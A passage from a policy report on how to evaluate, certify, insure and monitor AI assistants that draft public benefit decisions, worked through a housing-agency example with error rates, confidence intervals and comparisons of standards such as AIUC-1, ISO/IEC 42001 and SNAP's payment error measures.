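The pass marks apply to the observed result, with no allowance for chance. A service whose true rate is 89 per cent would pass a single sample of 1,000 questions about one time in six. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese AI companies.

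The refusal tests are the part most worth copying. The second one prevents a model from passing by refusing everything, which would work if the scheme checked only whether the model refuses the questions it should refuse. The housing agency could test abstention the same way, using 300 claims that the regulations and case file settle and 300 that lack a decisive document. It might require the assistant to abstain on at least 95 per cent of the incomplete claims and at most 5 per cent of the others.

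Providers have to update the question bank at least monthly and repeat their safety assessment after important model updates. They must publicly disclose their services' limitations and summary information about their models, but they don't have to publish test results.

### What insurers can price

Insurers have a financial reason to want better evidence. Much of the risk from AI agents currently falls under what Trout and colleagues call "silent coverage", where existing policies may cover losses that insurers did not consider when setting the price. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies instead. A company that sells the housing assistant might have a professional liability policy that covers wrongful refusals this year but excludes them after renewal.

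Losing insurance can stop a business from operating. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of tankers carrying Iranian oil, which could unload at almost no major terminals without liability insurance. No general rule requires AI suppliers to have insurance, but a public agency could make it a condition of its tender.

Insurers normally estimate future losses from past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too quickly for this to work well, and propose using evaluation scores as a substitute for some of the missing claims data. The insurer would also adjust the price for the design of the system and its safeguards. In its simplest form, the calculation is

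expected loss = wrong decisions per year × share that lead to a claim × average cost of a claim

Suppose the housing agency decides 10,000 cases a year, 6,250 of them from eligible families. The assistant drafts wrongful refusals for 6 per cent of these families, and caseworkers catch 80 per cent of the errors. Of the families still wrongly refused, one in five claims compensation, at an average cost of €4,000.

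| Evidence about caseworkers' checks | Wrongful refusals after checking | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1.2% | €60,000 |
| Range if caseworkers caught 12 of 15 errors | 0.4–2.7% | €20,000–135,000 |
| Range if they caught 80 of 100 errors | 0.8–1.7% | €40,000–85,000 |

The best estimate is the same in both cases, but the larger trial rules out the most expensive possibilities. An insurer that adds a margin for uncertainty could therefore charge less, which gives the supplier a reason to pay for the larger trial. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist made a similar argument when speaking to Fortune (2025), comparing AIUC-1 with the airbags and anti-lock brakes that earn drivers a lower insurance rate.

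A certificate alone isn't enough for an insurer, which also needs the error rate, the number of different claims tested and the date of the test. The insurer has to estimate the likelihood and cost of compensation from other sources.

Test scores also don't show how many customers will suffer losses at the same time. According to Trout and colleagues, over 80 per cent of deployments depend on three model providers. If one provider releases an update that causes its model to misread pending payments, forty agencies could start making the same mistake in the same week. Even if each agency's test was accurate when it was done, the insurer would face forty sets of claims at once and need enough capital to pay them.

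### Mixed incentives

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC might lose both a certification client and an insurance customer if its tests are strict. Zeltser compares this to credit rating, where companies pay the agencies that rate their debt. That arrangement helped make ratings too generous before the 2008 crash.

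The auditors have a related problem, because vendors choose their own auditors and audit firms compete for repeat business. AIUC accredits these auditors itself, while outside organisations accredit the certification bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. AIUC also helps vendors close gaps before the test, which would also be a problem under ISO/IEC 42006, because that standard forbids certification bodies to advise their clients on AI management systems. Schellman stresses that it only assesses and gives no advice, but it doesn't run the hallucination test.

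AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. This does distinguish AIUC from a rating agency, which doesn't have to pay when a bond it rated defaults. The strength of the incentive depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC's exposure comes through commission on business it brings to a partner insurer. If so, the partner bears the first loss, and AIUC loses money later if the partner cuts the commission or ends the arrangement. Mindgard sells AI security tests, so it isn't neutral either.

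The reply is weakest for people like the housing applicants. An insurer loses money only when somebody makes a successful claim, and many families wrongly refused support will never appeal or sue. A certifier guided by insured losses would therefore have more reason to look for errors that harm companies with lawyers than for errors that harm these families. A vendor may also buy the certificate without the insurance, and AIUC then faces no claims from that customer.

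Linking assessment to insurance can still be better than the alternatives. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance as a remedy for developers picking their own safety auditors, because insurers would then risk their own capital on the assessment. This argument is most convincing if the company that assesses the risk also pays the losses and earns nothing from selling certificates.

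The housing agency can avoid much of the problem by having its records office run the final test, as suggested in Section 6, because a lenient certifier can't change the error rate the office measures. This costs more than asking for a certificate, but the agency needs the test for its own evaluation anyway.

### Audits of frontier developers in the United States

Two new US arrangements also involve outside auditors, but they apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

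Neither account mentions testing the accuracy of products that other companies build on these models. An auditor examining a developer's internal controls would have no reason to review housing case files. If the assistant's supplier offers such an audit as proof of accuracy, the agency should ask for test results on benefit claims instead.

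## What an evaluation stack can show against each requirement

The housing agency can start its evidence file now, although the European accuracy standard is not yet available. In this example, the agency's own staff build the assistant on a rented model, which makes the agency the provider. They compile the file in December 2026, a year before the EU duties apply to benefit systems. Other agencies may soon need similar files. In May, the non-profit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic announced that they were developing tools for caseworkers who handle US food benefits, according to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026).

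| Requirement | Best evidence the agency could have | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A metric fixed beforehand | A protocol dated before the test, with a definition of an error and a limit of 2 per cent for wrongful refusals | Whether 2 per cent is acceptable, since neither the AI Act nor any standard gives a figure |
| A declared accuracy level | Two caseworkers' review of drafts for 300 randomly chosen closed claims: errors in six, or 2 per cent (interval 0.9 to 4.3) | Accuracy under January's savings limit, on files in other languages, and after caseworkers' checks |
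| Consistency across runs | 60 of the claims, run five times each: the same conclusion every time for 57, or 95 per cent (86 to 98) | Errors that recur in every run |
| Robustness to changed inputs | The 300 claims again, with crooked scans, reordered pages and different names | The effect of changes nobody thought to test, and of deliberate attacks |
| Monitoring after release | A plan to decide 25 random claims a month a second time, and to track appeals | Everything until launch, and small changes in the error rate afterwards |
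| Traceable records | Every transcript and score, with the versions of the model, prompts, regulations and LLM judge | Whether the scores are right, and what the supplier changes without notice |

Fixing a metric and keeping records mostly take discipline. The results on accuracy, consistency and robustness all come from the same 300 closed claims, so a poor choice of claims would weaken all three.

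### What counts as one error

A provider could truthfully declare any of three error rates for the same 300 drafts. The declared 2 per cent is the share of drafts that contain an error, which is six drafts. If each draft contains 12 findings and each faulty draft has one wrong finding, 0.17 per cent of the 3,600 findings are wrong. If two of those errors changed the conclusion, the error rate for decisions is 0.7 per cent.

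The public test closest to the assistant's work is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which has 459 questions about SNAP, the US food benefits programme. An LLM judge marks each answer against criteria that policy experts have validated. The best model in October, Claude Opus 5, met 76.93 per cent of the criteria, but the share of its answers that met every criterion could be much lower. With an average of 6.4 criteria per question, that share would be about 19 per cent if failures were independent. It is probably higher, because failures tend to cluster in difficult questions.

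The judge also makes mistakes. In a comparison with experts, it marked as failed 15 of the 82 criteria that the experts marked as passed, and marked as passed 7 of the 40 that they marked as failed. Correcting for these errors would raise the best score to about 93 per cent, but the comparison is so small that the true figure could be anywhere above about 80 per cent.

Two evaluations that report the same quality may measure different things. In *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) give the example of three papers that all report "fluency". One measured how fluent people found a question, another measured grammar, and the third measured grammar and logic together. Belz et al. draw on surveys of 933 experiments to propose 114 standard criteria with definitions.

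Two of these criteria would suit the housing assistant. "Absence of additions" would cover a rented garage that appears nowhere in the case file, and "consistency with input" would cover the statement about the adult son, which contradicts the file. The outdated savings limit needs a criterion from another branch of their taxonomy, in which evaluators compare the output with something outside the system.

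For now, the agency should state its error rate per finding, per draft and per decision, and define each error it counts. Its figures still won't be fully comparable with another agency's. Belz and colleagues deliberately leave experimental design out of their definitions, so two agencies could use the same criterion and still divide their drafts into different numbers of findings.

### Weighing errors by severity

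Some errors, such as a wrong date in a draft, are usually harmless, but a wrong finding on eligibility can cost a family its rent. SNAP weighs errors by money, and a state's payment error rate is the total overpaid or underpaid divided by the total benefits issued (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). Differences within the tolerance, which was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year, don't count. From October 2027, a state with a rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay part of the cost of its benefits.

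The housing agency could apply the same method to its six faulty drafts. Suppose the 250 eligible families in the test are entitled to €125,000 a month in total.

| Error | Drafts | Total monthly error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date or page number | 3 | €0 |
| Amount wrong by €40 | 2 | €80 |
| Eligible family refused €500 | 1 | €500 |

The error rate measured in money is 0.46 per cent, and the single refusal accounts for 86 per cent of it. A tolerance of €50 would exclude the two smaller errors and lower the rate to 0.4 per cent.

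Money is an imperfect measure of harm. A €500 overpayment costs the agency €500, but a family refused that amount could lose its home. The SNAP measure also has a gap that the housing agency shouldn't copy. State auditors sample households that receive benefits, so a family wrongly refused all support isn't counted in the payment error rate. A state could lower its rate by refusing doubtful applications.

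The researchers at Princeton University recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity alongside the average. The agency could apply this by setting separate limits for wrongful refusals, wrong amounts and defects that don't affect payment. But the most serious class usually has the least evidence. One wrongful refusal among 250 eligible claims is a rate of 0.4 per cent, with an interval from about 0.1 to 2.2 per cent, so the test doesn't quite confirm that the assistant meets a 2 per cent limit.

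Software could check every draft, instead of a sample, for the most serious errors. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that compares a welfare agency's stated reasons with a formal version of California's food benefit rules. A simple version for housing would compare the applicant's savings of €6,500 with the limit of €8,000 and reject any draft that called the savings too high. But if the draft misread the bank statement and put the savings at €9,000, the software would accept the refusal because it follows from the rules. Someone would also have to update the encoded limit every January.

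### Live use without reference answers

Once the assistant is in use, nobody knows the right answer to a claim when the draft appears. The caseworker's signature is a weak substitute because the caseworker has already read the draft. NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of reference answers among the main barriers, citing research that such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. Workshop participants also wanted performance baselines, and thresholds for how far a system may deviate from them before someone reviews it.

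SNAP's audits are the best example to follow. Every month, auditors choose random cases, reread the files, interview the participants again and collect new information. This can reveal facts that any test on closed files would miss, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. In a simulation of AI checks on SNAP cases, Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI can't detect undisclosed jobs, because they usually leave no trace in the documents.

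Such audits take a lot of staff time, so the housing agency might manage only 25 claims a month. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever two or more of the 25 drafts contain errors. If the error rate rose from 2 to 6 per cent, the agency would raise an alarm in only about 45 per cent of months. At the normal rate of 2 per cent, it would still raise a false alarm in 9 per cent of months. A larger sample would detect the change sooner, as would extra checks after any update, when a problem is most likely.

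The agency could ask caseworkers to rate each draft, which would cost much less. However, a workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so the agency could use the ratings to help find faults but not to estimate how common those faults are.

Errors can also be hard to trace to their cause, because the search software, the model's supplier and the agency's case system may keep separate logs. If each draft has the same reference number in all three, staff can tell whether the search returned the old regulations or the model misread the new ones. These logs contain details of applicants' finances, so the agency has to restrict access and decide how long to keep them.

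### When the supplier changes the model

An update can void the accuracy, consistency and robustness results at once. A newer model isn't always better at this work, as Vals AI's October scores demonstrate:

| Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.9% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% | GPT-6 Sol | 56.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.4% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.9% |

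Claude Opus 4.7 graded every model, but it may grade a new model's style more harshly, which could account for part of a drop in scores.

If the contract guarantees a fixed model version and notice of changes, as suggested in Section 3, the agency can test the replacement on the same claims. Suppose the old version makes errors on 6 of 300 claims and the new one on 12, with 3 claims in common. The new version corrects three of the old errors and makes nine new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. So the test doesn't establish that the update is worse, even though the number of errors has doubled.

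Reading the nine newly wrong drafts is more informative. If seven of them mishandle pending insurance payments, the agency has a good reason to delay the update, whatever the result of the significance test. It can't delay forever, because suppliers retire old versions. One participant in NIST's workshops described the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors". An agency without spare caseworkers may have to choose between using an untested model and having no assistant.

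### Test questions and real cases

Scores also depend on how closely a test resembles real use. In a study that Vals AI published in June, models met an average of 28 per cent of the criteria when they had to answer a single message without web search, and 58 per cent when they could search and ask follow-up questions. Neither figure predicts the performance of an assistant that works from a case file and a database of regulations.

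*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested language models on documents from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help follow themes through a case, but they couldn't correctly identify which notes contained information about the family's goals, especially in complex cases. The housing agency's test should therefore include long, disordered files about as often as they occur in practice.

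Even a test on real files may not show whether a tool helps staff. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Colorado of a tool that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claims. Eight adjudicators worked on 200 historical claims, using the tool in alternate weeks. Reviewers then compared the questions without knowing who or what had written them.

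The reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions in 54 per cent of comparisons and the state's original questions in 31 per cent. All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, but the questions they wrote with it were no better on average than those they wrote without it, and it saved a negligible four seconds per claim.

The contrast arose because the questions adjudicators wrote without the tool in the trial were also better than the original ones. These adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, had more time, or taken more care because researchers were watching. Without a control group, the state could easily have credited the tool with the improvement. Any trial the housing agency runs should therefore include caseworkers who decide claims without the assistant. It would still not reproduce the pressure of a real backlog, under which Magesh and colleagues think the tool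 might help most.

A tool that does well in a trial may also fall out of use. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot for benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles improved accuracy by an average of 40 per cent in a randomised trial, but that caseworkers tended to use it less over time during a 14-week live pilot. According to Nava, the trial involved 125 caseworkers and hypothetical client questions.

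Citations might make caseworkers' checks less effective. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model. Physicians resisted the model's wrong advice 35 per cent of the time when a citation supported it, and 92 per cent of the time when none did. The wrong answers with supporting citations may have been more plausible, so the citations might not explain the whole difference. Even so, the agency's trial should include wrong drafts with convincing citations, since the assistant cites a source for every finding.

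### Errors over many steps

So far, the assistant only drafts assessments. A later version might request missing documents, update the case record and schedule a payment, which would make it an AI agent. If a task has 20 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, and any error spoils the result, the agent completes only 82 per cent of tasks correctly. If it detects and corrects half of its errors, the figure rises to about 90 per cent.

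This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but often they aren't. If the search returns last year's regulations at step 3, the agent may carry out the other 19 steps perfectly, for an average step score of 95 per cent, and still refuse an eligible family.

The agency should therefore test complete tasks in a copy of its case system. Testers can also insert faults, such as an outdated regulation, and record whether the agent notices. They should vary the wording of the instructions as well, because the Princeton researchers found that agents often coped with technical failures such as timeouts but could fail when someone reworded a request.

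Complete tasks take longer to run and grade than single drafts, so the agency can run fewer of them. Until it has enough results, it should have a caseworker confirm every action that is hard to reverse. This limits the damage only if the caseworker reads what the agent proposes, which becomes less likely after many confirmations in one day.

### The Vector Institute's framework

Raza and colleagues designed a unified framework to combine such results in one profile. They convert each score into one of five bands, from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent". They also check whether each test measures what it should, whether repeated runs and different raters agree, whether the model saw the questions in training, and whether the statistics are sound. An independent evaluator reviews each submission, and another repeats a 2 per cent sample.

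These checks would help the housing agency already. For example, they would expose a judge that favours long drafts. The bands are much less convincing, as the default rules lead to some odd results:

| Result | Band |
|---|---|
| A document-based system supports 80% of its claims | Excellent |
| An image-based system leaves 20% of its claims unsupported | Below expectations |
| An agent takes one forbidden action in every 20-step task | Good |
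| An agent takes one forbidden action in every 25-step task | Excellent |

The document and image systems have the same error rate but get very different bands. In a housing draft with 12 findings, 80 per cent support would mean two or three unsupported findings. For agents, the rule divides forbidden actions by steps, so an agent can get a better band on a longer task with the same number of violations.

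The abstention rule is also strange because, read literally, it gives the top band to a system that declines 10 to 30 per cent of uncertain cases. An assistant that correctly abstained on 95 per cent of claims missing a decisive document would score worse. Raza and colleagues describe the thresholds as defaults and plan to adjust them for particular uses.

Raza and colleagues' mapping to the EU AI Act covers Articles 51 to 56, on general-purpose models, but not the duties on testing, accuracy and monitoring that will apply to the housing assistant. Measures of whether text answers agree across runs, and of risks that accumulate over an agent's steps, are not yet in operation. Raza and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether systems with good profiles do better in use.

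Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, propose another way to link technical functions to legal norms. They warn that such a tool should not be a stamp of approval or a guarantee of correctness. For now, the same caution applies to the Vector Institute's framework. The agency could use the framework's checks on the evaluation and leave the bands out of its file.

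### The dispute over thresholds

The Princeton researchers want numerical reliability targets to inform decisions on deploying AI. They point to aircraft systems, which must meet specific targets before entering service, depending on how serious a failure would be. The strongest argument for such targets is that a supplier can't choose a limit it already meets, like the 7 per cent in Section 3.

Lawmakers can set an error threshold for benefits, as Congress did when it set SNAP's at 6 per cent. Congress could do this because the states were already measuring payment errors in a common way. According to Chohlas-Wood, some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme to avoid the new costs that come with the threshold. A badly designed threshold could therefore harm the people it should protect.

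Belz and colleagues argue for prescribed methods because nobody can draw conclusions from several independent evaluations without knowing whether they measured the same thing. A regulator's standard could include their criteria, and an inspector could then compare the criteria a developer tested with those the standard requires. Without defined criteria, a supplier facing a 2 per cent error limit could count errors by finding and report 0.17 per cent.

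Disclosure works best when the reader can act on it. A large agency can reject a supplier that declares an error rate of 6 per cent, but an applicant can't choose a different agency. Methods and disclosure alone leave that applicant dependent on someone else's judgment of what is acceptable.

ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework come closest to relying on process duties alone. The best argument for this approach is that such duties outlast fixed metrics (Section 2). Manheim and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, write that standards produced today "are unlikely to be sufficient in a year". The model that led Public Benefits Bench in the June study had fallen to thirteenth place by October.

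But Manheim and colleagues also want monitoring to be a public process, so their argument doesn't support leaving each organisation to check itself. Parts of a standard also go out of date at different rates. Test questions and model scores may be out of date within months, while the definition of a wrongful refusal could last for many years. A standard can specify the definition, the random sampling and the reporting of uncertainty, and leave the choice of test software open.

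Standards should therefore start by prescribing test methods, along with process duties to keep the tests current. Thresholds for each use could follow once comparable results exist. For housing support, the ministry is better placed than an international committee to set them. Before it sets a limit, it could have every local agency decide a random sample of claims, including refused ones, a second time and publish the results for a year.

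The ministry should also measure how often decisions made without the assistant are wrong. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44 per cent of SNAP denials are incorrect. In the earlier test of the housing assistant on 400 claims, 15 of its 160 refusals were wrong, or about 9 per cent. The two figures may define an incorrect refusal differently, and the second describes drafts before a caseworker checks them. If human decisions on housing claims were anywhere near as unreliable as SNAP denials are estimated to be, a strict limit on the assistant alone could keep a worse process in place.
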